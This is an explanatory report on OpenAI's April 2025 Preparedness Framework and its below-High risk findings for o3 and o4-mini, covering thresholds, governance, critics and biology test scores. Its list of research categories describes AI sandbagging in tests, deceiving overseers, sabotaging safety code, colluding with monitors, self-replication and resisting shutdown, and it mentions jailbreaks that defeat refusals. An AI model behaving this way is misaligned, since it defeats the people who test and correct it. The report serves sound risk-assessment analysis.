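# OpenAI's risk determinations for o3 and o4-mini under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework

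## What were o3 and o4-mini, and what is the Preparedness Framework?

OpenAI o3 and OpenAI o4-mini were two large language models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 16 April 2025. The day before, OpenAI had published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests models for severe risks and decides what safeguards they need. o3 and o4-mini were the first models it judged under the new version. In the system card, a report published with the models that describes their safety tests and results, OpenAI (2025) stated that neither model reached the High threshold in biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI can release a model that reaches this threshold only with sufficient safeguards in place. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI staff that reviews test results and advises the company's leadership,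 made the finding.

Both models are now gone from ChatGPT, but the framework is still in use. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed a model at the framework's top level, Critical, for the first time, because of the model's hacking ability. By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### The two models

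A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. This written reasoning, called its chain of thought, can be long. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI wrote in the card that the models learn through this training to refine their reasoning, try different strategies and recognise mistakes.

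Reasoning models tend to give better answers when they reason for longer. In its launch post, *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) reported that while developing o3 it had increased both the computing power for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning at the time of use by another factor of ten, and that performance was still improving. This complicates testing for dangerous capabilities, because a model given more time to reason may succeed at tasks it failed in the test.

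The main novelty in April 2025 was tool use. For the first time, OpenAI's reasoning models could use and combine all of ChatGPT's tools: web search, Python, analysis of uploaded files and images, and image generation. They could do this within the chain of thought, running a search or a short program partway through their reasoning and using the result to continue. OpenAI gave the example of a user who asks how summer energy use in California will compare with last year's. The model can look up public utility data, write Python code to build a forecast, draw a graph and explain what drives the prediction, and it can search again if the first results are inadequate. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach the models when and how to use tools.

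The models could also use images in their reasoning. They could crop, enlarge or rotate a user's photograph as they worked, so an upside-down page or a blurred whiteboard was no longer a serious obstacle. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) reports a score of 95.7% on V*, a test of finding details in pictures. The same post lists weaknesses: needlessly long chains of image operations, basic misreadings of pictures, and different results across repeated attempts at the same problem.

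o3 was the larger and more capable of the pair. Outside experts found that it made 20% fewer major errors than o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, on difficult real-world tasks. o4-mini was smaller, faster and cheaper, and OpenAI could therefore let people use it much more. It was not weaker at everything. With a Python interpreter to hand, it solved 99.5% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, at the first attempt, against 98.4% for o3. A safety verdict on the bigger model could not simply carry over to the smaller one.

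From the first day, subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro and Team plans could use both models, free users could try o4-mini, and outside developers could build on either through OpenAI's API. An early version of o3 had already reached the public through deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the internet in many steps and compiles what it finds (OpenAI, *Deep Research System Card*, 2025). That card dates from February 2025, when the older framework still applied.

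### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Many useful skills are also dangerous. A model that can work out why a laboratory procedure failed may help both a vaccine researcher and somebody trying to grow a pathogen. Skill at finding software flaws helps both people who repair systems and people who break into them. Once a model is public, the developer no longer chooses who has access to this help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the policy, gives another reason to identify risks early. Safeguards such as tighter security take a long time to build, so the company wants warning before a model needs them.

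The 2023 document covered only catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the severe harm or death of many people. Offensive language, bias and everyday factual errors fall outside that definition, and OpenAI handles them by other means.

OpenAI presented this work in 2023 as one way of meeting voluntary commitments it had made that July. In May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026).

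Testing begins while a model is still in training. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training, and the launch candidate is the version the developer proposes to release. Results from a checkpoint do not automatically hold for the launch candidate. OpenAI (2025) disclosed in the system card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model released on 31 January 2025, that outside red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, had tested a near-final checkpoint. The launched model had gone through some further training, but OpenAI judged that the red-teamers' findings still applied. For o3 and o4-mini, the company ran automated tests throughout training and again on the launch candidates. It also gave outside organisations early access, and the amount of time they had for testing became a point of dispute.

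A released model refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who counts refusals as failures can underestimate its capabilities. OpenAI therefore also tests a helpful-only model, an internal version trained to answer even unsafe requests. This is one part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full capability through prompts, tools or further training. Testers may also add scaffolding, software that lets the model run commands and work through a task in many steps.

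OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because testers cannot be sure they have tried everything. It warns that better prompts, longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out more capability. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since it may result from the tester's methods. Judgments that a model falls below a threshold depend heavily on such scores.

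Web browsing can inflate a model's test scores. If the answers to a test are online, a model with a search tool can find them without having the skill the test is meant to measure. OpenAI calls this contamination, and to avoid it, the company reported only results without browsing for some tests of o3 and o4-mini.

Scores also depend on how many tries the model gets. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose that a model has probability p of solving a certain task on any single attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in k attempts is then

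1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p = 0.1, the model succeeds 10% of the time with one attempt and about 72% of the time with twelve. OpenAI used pass@12 for its hacking exercises and pass@1 for most of its programming tests. The choice is reasonable because a hacker can often keep trying until something works, while an employer wants a programmer's fix to work the first time. But percentages with different values of k are not comparable.

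### The first framework, December 2023

OpenAI published the beta version of the Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. It covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, persuasion and model autonomy. Cybersecurity meant using a model to attack computer systems, and persuasion concerned a model's power to change what people believe or do. Model autonomy concerned a model's ability to act without supervision, which OpenAI considered a precondition for copying itself out of the company's control, gathering resources or improving itself.

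Each category had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. At Low, a model added little to what was already available; in CBRN, for instance, it was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. Critical was the worst case, such as a model that could conduct AI research entirely by itself. The decisions OpenAI actually faced were between Medium and High. The table below gives shortened definitions of these two levels, with the ratings that o3-mini received in January 2025.

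| Category | Medium | High | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled attackers much more productive, for example by cutting the time for key tasks by more than half | Develops high-value attacks on well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | Low |
| CBRN | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat | Medium |
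| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches a person able to change opinion across a whole country | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or handles well-specified coding tasks in a simple setting | Carries out open-ended, novel machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards self-improvement | Medium |

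OpenAI conceded that these levels were "speculative" and expected to revise them as research advanced.

OpenAI gave a model two scores in each category. The pre-mitigation score was for the model without safeguards, in the most dangerous form the testers knew how to produce, and the post-mitigation score was for the model with safeguards in place. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was Medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was High or below. If the pre-mitigation score was High, OpenAI also had to strengthen its security so that nobody could steal the model and run it without the safeguards.

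OpenAI could therefore still release a model with High capability. In OpenAI's hypothetical example, a model scores High on persuasion when training ends. The company withholds deployment, protects the model against theft, adds safeguards and tests it again. It may release the model once the post-mitigation score falls to Medium. Restricting access to trusted users could count as one of the safeguards.

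Within OpenAI, a Preparedness team ran the tests and reported to the SAG, which weighed the evidence and made recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive named, made the final decision, which the board of directors could reverse. The leadership appointed the SAG's members and could act without the group's participation. OpenAI promised that qualified independent parties would audit the evaluations at intervals set by the SAG.

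o3-mini shows how the system worked shortly before OpenAI replaced it. The SAG rated the model Medium overall. It was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium on autonomy, thanks to better programming and research engineering, although it still did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research, the ability that a High rating required. The SAG could have given lower scores to the version with safeguards. It kept them the same, OpenAI explained, "to err on the side of caution". o3-mini thus went on sale at the highest level that the deployment rule allowed, in three categories out of four. One step up in any of them after mitigation would have blocked the release.

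### From four levels to two

On 7 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still described "medium or below" as its deployment rule in an update on its voluntary commitments for that month's AI summit in Paris. Version 2 of the framework, announced just over two months later in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped that rule. It kept only two levels, High and Critical, and required sufficient safeguards for each. It kept biological and chemical risks as a category, made self-improvement a category of its own, and moved nuclear and radiological risks and other forms of autonomy to a list of areas for further study. It also removed persuasion from the framework entirely; OpenAI now deals with it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

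The change makes the January and April ratings hard to compare. o3-mini was rated Low in cybersecurity and Medium in CBRN, but the new scheme doesn't distinguish between levels below High. A model could become considerably more dangerous and keep the same rating, as long as it stayed below High. Measuring how far o3 and o4-mini had moved beyond o3-mini therefore requires looking at the test scores and at where OpenAI set the new threshold for High.

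## How does the April 2025 framework decide whether a model has reached High?

A model reaches High when it could make an existing kind of severe harm significantly more likely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2023, OpenAI used the same dollar threshold but didn't specify a number of deaths.

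Whether a model has reached High depends only on what it can do, and OpenAI assesses the safeguards separately. In version 2, OpenAI dropped the 2023 framework's post-mitigation scores, which came from repeating the capability tests on a safeguarded model, because it considered that approach flawed. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, agreed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). He argued that a safeguarded model will usually refuse a tester's direct request for something dangerous, but users can get past the refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat the model's safety training.

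### Which risks OpenAI tracks

OpenAI measures a capability at every covered release if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the size defined above.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
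- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to stop it.

OpenAI uses the term "Tracked Categories" for the areas that qualify. In April 2025 there were three: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each category, OpenAI keeps a threat model, which is an account of how the capability could lead to severe harm. The SAG has to approve each threat model.

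The removal of persuasion drew the most criticism. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need a society-wide response and that persuasion does not fit the criteria, but it did not say which criterion persuasion fails. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), writing in his AI newsletter (*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*), could find only one it might fail, the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He thought persuasion might well meet that requirement, because people whom a model has persuaded may not want to undo the effect, so a harm that is reversible in theory could prove permanent.

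Other experts were divided on the change. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quoted Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who considered it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An unnamed safety researcher told them that persuasion is difficult to test before release and that OpenAI could reasonably deal with it through its terms of service. OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which includes a risk tier for harmful manipulation.

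OpenAI also split the old category of model autonomy. It made self-improvement a Tracked Category because a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in AI capabilities could have consequences that nobody can predict or reverse. It moved the rest to a new list of Research Categories, areas that it studies but does not yet tie to firm thresholds. There are five:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.
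- Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, make copies, resist shutdown and acquire resources.
- Sandbagging means behaving differently in a test than in real use, typically by performing worse.
- Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers, sabotaging safety code and colluding with the models that monitor it.
- Nuclear and radiological capability is the ability to help someone create or obtain such a weapon.

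The nuclear change caused little argument. OpenAI wrote that basic design information is public, but that the expertise needed for a working weapon is classified and fissile material is hard to get, so the company cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Mowshowitz could accept that, but he strongly opposed the demotion of autonomy and replication, which OpenAI had justified by saying its threat models were not yet mature enough. He took RepliBench, a new test of the skills a model needs to copy itself, as a sign that models were already close. He argued that a risk does not go away just because nobody can quantify it yet, and that OpenAI should define High and Critical levels for these areas even if it has to judge them without measurements.

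OpenAI also dropped "unknown unknowns", its 2023 commitment to keep looking for dangers outside the listed categories. Stein-Perlman was glad, since he thought the commitment had never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it. Mowshowitz wanted to keep it because a model more capable than its developers might cause harm in a way they hadn't listed.

### What High and Critical mean

The table paraphrases the thresholds and lists the protections that OpenAI requires at High. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

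| Tracked Category | High | Required at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with tools and equipment, completes the production of a biological threat without human help |
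| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external release; safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
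| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |

OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them to judge the whole biological and chemical category, because biological threats can be more severe than chemical ones.

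If a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025 it had not specified any, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced the rewrite only in August 2026, when Astra seemed to have reached Critical already.

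OpenAI requires security controls at High in every category, meant to prevent theft of the model. They include strict limits on which staff have access, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. Stein-Perlman noted that most of the text consists of general principles, from which outsiders cannot judge how secure OpenAI is.

A model that reached High in self-improvement would require only these controls. OpenAI could therefore release it to the public without special safeguards against misuse, and use it internally without safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI treats this level as an early warning, by which point it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security that Critical would require. Stein-Perlman tentatively wished that High also triggered misalignment safeguards for internal use. Mowshowitz pointed out that the rule would let OpenAI sell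 access to anything short of a superhuman AI researcher, although he expected the company to keep a model close to that level from its competitors for ordinary business reasons.

The Research Categories make this less clear. If a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any Tracked Category, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response". Stein-Perlman could not tell whether the report was required, or when OpenAI would test for long-range autonomy.

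When OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse, it must address every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one argument. It may argue that the model refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks, that monitoring will stop abusers before they do too much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Stein-Perlman objected that this phrase could describe any level of danger and that OpenAI does not say how sure it has to be.

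### How precise are the thresholds?

The biological threshold does not specify how many novices a model must help. Stein-Perlman asked whether it means 0.01% of them or 100%. Suppose 100,000 people with a basic technical background tried to make a known pathogen with a model's help. At 0.01%, ten of them would succeed because of the model. Ten extra people with a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe, but a laboratory trial with a few dozen volunteers would almost certainly miss an effect that small. Testers who assume the higher figure could therefore clear a model that meets the threshold at the lower one.

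OpenAI also narrowed this threshold. In 2023, a model that enabled an expert to develop any new kind of threat counted as High. OpenAI explained that even a weak new threat would be an early sign of catastrophic ones, against which defences such as vaccines might not exist. In version 2, helping experts develop a new threat counts only towards Critical, and only if the threat is highly dangerous, so a weaker one no longer meets either threshold. Mowshowitz nevertheless thought the new biological and chemical definitions made more sense than the old ones.

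The definition is stricter because it compares new models with the tools of a fixed date, 2021. OpenAI cannot excuse a new model by showing that it is only slightly more helpful than last year's, because small improvements since 2021 add up.

In cybersecurity, the dispute is over the word "automating". Stein-Perlman worried that models might make human hackers far more effective before they could automate an attack, and that such a model would stay below High. It would have been Medium under the first version, but version 2 has no Medium level. However, High covers a model that removes bottlenecks to larger-scale hacking, and OpenAI introduces the two kinds of automation with "including". The SAG could therefore count a large boost to human hackers as High, but the framework doesn't require it to. Mowshowitz considered the new cybersecurity thresholds essentially the same as the old ones,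 and he already feared that High was set too high and that models might pass quickly from there to Critical.

Stein-Perlman was less worried about biological, chemical and cyber misuse in general. He reasoned that if users can access a model only through the company's servers, small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the company can then withdraw the model. That argument works better for hacking than for biology, where a single successful attack could cause large-scale harm.

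The self-improvement threshold compares a model's effect on research with that of giving everyone a hypothetical assistant. Mowshowitz found it strange that OpenAI had not simply specified a percentage speedup, and guessed that the assistant would mean something like 50% or 100%. He also questioned the choice of 2024 as the baseline. He thought OpenAI would already have been very close to High in April 2025 if measured against 2021. Stein-Perlman did not object to the threshold and was not frightened by the self-improvement capabilities of models below it.

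Both considered Critical very demanding in at least one category. For self-improvement, one of OpenAI's two signs of Critical is a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's own example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Three months contain about 13 weeks. By the time OpenAI could confirm the pattern, it would have gone through

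13 ÷ 4 ≈ 3 generations.

Mowshowitz put the figure at four or more, because each new model would speed up work on the next. OpenAI does call this a lagging indicator, and it would also act if it first noticed the other sign, a superhuman research agent.

### Which releases the framework covers

Before any of these thresholds matters, OpenAI has to decide whether a release needs an assessment. The framework covers a new or updated deployment if it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold and no existing Safeguards Report, OpenAI's internal case that its protections are adequate, deals with the resulting risk. OpenAI gives these examples:

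- every frontier model that it plans to release, such as o1 or o3;
- an agent, meaning a system that acts with some independence, if it substantially advances what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it;
- a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers train it further or download it;
- an updated or distilled model that turns out to be unexpectedly more capable.

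The SAG settles unclear cases.

On 14 April 2025, a day before version 2 of the framework appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model for software developers, without a system card. It said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The model still scored 21.4 percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*.

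OpenAI could have argued that GPT-4.1 was unlikely to reach High if the reasoning models it had already tested, such as o1 and o3-mini, were at least as capable in every dangerous area. But without a system card, outsiders could not check this. The first version of the framework was still in force when GPT-4.1 was released, and version 2 would not have settled whether it counted as a frontier model, because it gives examples of frontier models but no definition. OpenAI's promise to publish its findings, which it repeated on 15 April, applies to "each frontier model release", so OpenAI can leave out the evidence for a model it decides is not at the frontier. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful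 recent models.

A footnote in the framework extends a below-High verdict to models that OpenAI makes by distilling, fine-tuning or quantizing the model it judged. Distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, fine-tuning means training a model further for a particular purpose, and quantizing means storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run. Models made in these ways will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that they are significantly more capable.

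This saves much repeated work, since a compressed copy is rarely more dangerous than the original. But a mistake in one verdict can carry over to a whole family of models. OpenAI also can't discover an unexpected gain in capability without some testing, so the exception depends on good routine checks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised OpenAI for a related change, dropping its earlier promise to test fine-tuned models.

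### From test scores to a verdict

OpenAI runs every covered model through scalable evaluations, which are automated tests used as proxies for a capability threshold. It relies on them because advances in reasoning let it improve models often, sometimes without a major new training run, and laboratory studies are too slow to keep pace. For each test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. It did not publish these thresholds for o3 and o4-mini.

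OpenAI wants the tests to have high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous models that are flagged. Poor precision leads to unnecessary safeguards. Poor recall is the greater concern when a model is judged below High, because the tests may have missed a dangerous model.

Staff collect the results in a Capabilities Report, together with anything that affects how to read them, and submit it to the SAG. The group has three options:

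- It can decide that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards.
- It can decide that the model has not crossed it and recommend no further action, if the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds.
- It can ask for a deep dive, slower work such as red-teaming by experts, a laboratory study or an independent assessment, if it needs more evidence.

The SAG makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgement on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. A score above an indicative threshold is a warning, but the SAG may still conclude that the model is below High. OpenAI does not say what evidence should outweigh such a warning. A deep dive would be the obvious next step, but the SAG decides whether to do one.

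OpenAI also did not state how certain the group must be. For o3 and o4-mini, it reported only that the models "do not reach" High. In August 2026, it used a different standard. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced, before OpenAI had a firm verdict, that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. If the evidence makes High unlikely but still possible, a group that asks whether the model has probably reached High would not require the safeguards for that level, but a group that has to rule High out would.

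Stein-Perlman proposed a way to deal with this uncertainty. OpenAI regards its results as a lower bound on capability, he observed, but the purpose of testing is to find an upper bound. The company could get one by adding a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of how much better elicitation would raise the score. If s is the measured score, b the buffer and T the indicative threshold, the model would count as below the threshold only if

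s + b < T.

If the threshold were 60%, a model scoring 52% would pass unless a ten-point buffer lowered the cutoff to 50%. OpenAI writes that it takes such uncertainty into account, but it doesn't specify a margin. The closest it comes is in its plans for sandbagging, where it may use a conservative upper bound on the model's full capability.

If the SAG finds that a model has reached High, OpenAI prepares a Safeguards Report, which sets out the routes to severe harm, the protection against each and the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and publicly disclose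 the change. Its own safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's.

Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause pointed to a race to the bottom. Stein-Perlman liked the clause, partly because it could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. Neither the clause nor the Safeguards Report applied to o3 and o4-mini, because the SAG found both models below High.

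### Who makes the decision

As in 2023, the SAG advises, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, with or without the group's participation, and the board can reverse it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can demand information. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair of the committee in September 2024, when OpenAI also announced that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was no longer a member.

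The SAG's members serve one-year terms, which the leadership can renew. The leadership also appoints the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive material, and can report suspected violations of the framework.

Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group in April 2025. A company spokesperson said she had led it for two months and was in effect in charge of all governance work on these risks, including deciding which safeguards were necessary. OpenAI did not name the other members in the framework, so outsiders could not tell what expertise in biology or hacking the group had when it considered o3 and o4-mini, or whether any members had a stake in the launch.

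The Preparedness team ran the tests under the first version. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led the team since July 2024, announced in mid-April 2025 that he had left it three weeks earlier to work on healthcare applications. According to the spokesperson, Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new framework, and OpenAI had placed all safety governance under the SAG and divided the preparedness work among several teams. In 2023 OpenAI had required the Preparedness team to send a monthly report to the SAG, the leadership and the board, but version 2 has no such requirement.

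Mowshowitz wanted the Preparedness team, the SAG, the leadership and the board each to have a veto over releases and training, but concluded that the decision was Altman's alone. Stein-Perlman expected OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wanted, and doubted that the SAG or the board would object successfully. Both were predicting how people would behave, and the outcome could be better, since the written rules allow the board to overrule the leadership. But the SAG cannot block a release, and outside evaluation happens only if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it.

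According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI responded that the team still existed.

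## Why were the models judged below High in biology and chemistry?

OpenAI concluded that o3 and o4-mini could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but could not yet give novices meaningful help. For known threats, only help to novices counts towards High. OpenAI said in the system card that helping experts adds limited risk because they already know so much about the subject. It also called this capability a possible early sign of what later models would do.

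Under the first framework, a model that gave experts this kind of help was rated Medium. Under the April 2025 framework, it is just below High. The line between novices and experts is also blurred. A biology graduate who has never grown a virus is not an expert in OpenAI's sense, but knows far more than most people with "a basic technical background". OpenAI did not report testing how much the models helped novices or experts, and instead inferred this from tests of the models alone.

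### "On the cusp"

OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, the threshold for High. It expected models to cross that threshold in the near future.

OpenAI had first published this sentence seven weeks earlier, on 25 February 2025, in the card for deep research, the ChatGPT feature built on an early version of o3. In April it reused the wording to describe the distance to High, and acknowledged the source, although it had finished o3 and replaced its framework in the meantime. The February wording already fitted the new definition of High better than the old one, which required more than meaningful help.

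OpenAI said in both cards that it was putting more money into safeguards and harder tests. It also urged others to prepare for a time when information is no longer much of a barrier, for instance by better securing physical materials. It launched o3 and o4-mini with a monitor for biological risks, although their below-High rating did not require one. OpenAI has treated later models, including GPT-5.5 Instant, as High in biology and chemistry.

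### The four tests

OpenAI published results from four tests, all on biology, so its judgment about chemistry rests on biological evidence. The framework allows this on grounds of severity, but a model could in principle be more useful to a novice in chemistry than in biology.

| Test | Task | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers covering five stages of creating a biological threat | None given | Helpful-only versions of both models scored above 20% at every stage; the launch candidates refused all the operational planning steps |
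| Virology troubleshooting | 350 multiple-choice questions about laboratory experiments | Average human: 40% | Every model scored above the average, including the older GPT-4o |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 short-answer questions about faulty laboratory protocols | PhD scientists: median 42%, consensus 54% | Only the helpful-only o3 with web browsing passed the median; no model reached the consensus |
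| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to find in print | PhD experts: 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Every model plotted except o3-mini passed 63%; no version of o3 or o4-mini passed 80% |

OpenAI wrote the long-form questions and their marking scheme with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national-security work. It used a version of an earlier model, o1-preview, without safeguards to mark the answers, then compared the model's marks with a biosecurity expert's judgement and adjusted the scheme. OpenAI considers this test close to saturation, the point at which a test stops separating stronger models from weaker ones. The reported scores of "above 20%" at each stage are consistent with this, because 20% is only a minimum. Deep research had also scored above 20% at each stage in February.

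The virology questions came from SecureBio, a group that works on preventing pandemics. They test whether a model can work out what went wrong in an experiment, sometimes from an image. The questions were unpublished, so the models could not look up the answers. OpenAI reports a human average of 40% but does not say who the humans were. GPT-4o also beat that average, and OpenAI had never rated it High, so the average is very unlikely to have been the threshold for High. In February, a version of deep research without safeguards had scored 62% with browsing, 21 points more than GPT-4o.

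For ProtocolQA, OpenAI took multiple-choice questions from a dataset by the research organisation FutureHouse and removed the answer options, which made the questions harder and more realistic. Each question describes a published laboratory procedure with a serious error inserted, along with the disappointing result, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the same test.

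This was the models' weakest result relative to people, and it had also changed the most since February. The best score by any model was 28% then, but seven weeks later, in April, the helpful-only o3 with browsing scored above 42%. Contamination may explain some of the gain, since the original dataset is public and people discuss it online. In February, though, browsing changed the score of the released version of deep research by only one point.

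A test of 108 questions also leaves a good deal of room for chance. OpenAI warns that its confidence intervals reflect the randomness of a model's answers to the same questions and miss some of the variation between questions. If a model's true success rate on questions of this kind were 42%, the standard error from the choice of questions could be as large as

√(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 108) ≈ 4.7 percentage points,

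which gives a 95% range of roughly nine points either way. A model a few points below the median scientist on this set might be above the median on another.

The tacit knowledge test, also written with Gryphon Scientific, covers the same five stages and focuses on points where a lack of unwritten know-how would hold someone up. Some questions would require a person to track down the researchers who wrote relevant papers, know people in the field, or have tried the procedure. OpenAI never published the questions. Browsing added seven points to the o3 launch candidate's score and nothing to o4-mini's. The models passed the 80th percentile, which means they did better than four out of five of the PhD experts on knowledge that is supposed to be out of a beginner's reach.

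### Which results point towards High?

The tacit knowledge scores are the strongest sign of danger among the four. The long-form answers also suggest danger, because the helpful-only models seemed able to pull together relevant information at every stage. The launch candidates' refusals don't weaken this evidence, because they are a safeguard and don't show that the models lack the capability.

The ProtocolQA results are evidence against a High rating, as is the models' failure to reach the expert consensus on either of the two tests that had one. How reassuring these results are depends on what the baselines represent. OpenAI does not define "consensus", but it presumably combined the answers of several experts, so a model could score below it and still outscore nearly every one of those experts individually.

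A comparison with experts also does not show how much a model helps novices. A model that performs worse than the median PhD scientist may still far outperform a person with a basic technical background, and so may help that person a great deal. To measure that help, OpenAI would have needed to compare how novices did on these questions with and without a model, but it reported no novice baseline for any of the four evaluations.

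The February card had also included results from two other tests and a trial with outside experts. On BioLP-Bench, a published test on laboratory protocols, o3-mini and all later models beat the expert baseline of 38.4%. Deep research scored 90% on 1,520 biology questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. In the trial, biosecurity experts from the company Signature Science tried to get ideas for new threats out of deep research without its safeguards. They found its reasoning meaningfully better than o1's, but in 31 scenarios it never gave an answer that was both new and technically feasible.

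A separate group of experts looked at the evaluations, used an earlier model for a limited time and judged that the average novice would not be "fully enabled" to create a biological threat. This is the most direct evidence about novices in either card, but "fully enabled" is a higher standard than High, since a novice can get meaningful help without becoming fully able to create a threat. OpenAI reported no comparable judgement by biologists on the finished o3 or o4-mini. It also did not explain which results kept the models below the threshold, an omission that Stein-Perlman criticised in June 2025.

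### The Virology Capabilities Test

In the same month as the launch, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released the Virology Capabilities Test. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%. SecureBio gave the experts an advantage by matching each one's questions to the areas in which they considered themselves most competent, but o3 still beat 94% of them on those matched sets.

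The benchmark contains 322 practical problems, 221 of them with an image. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who wrote it, and SecureBio discarded those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. SecureBio also left out general molecular biology methods and some virology that it considered too hazardous.

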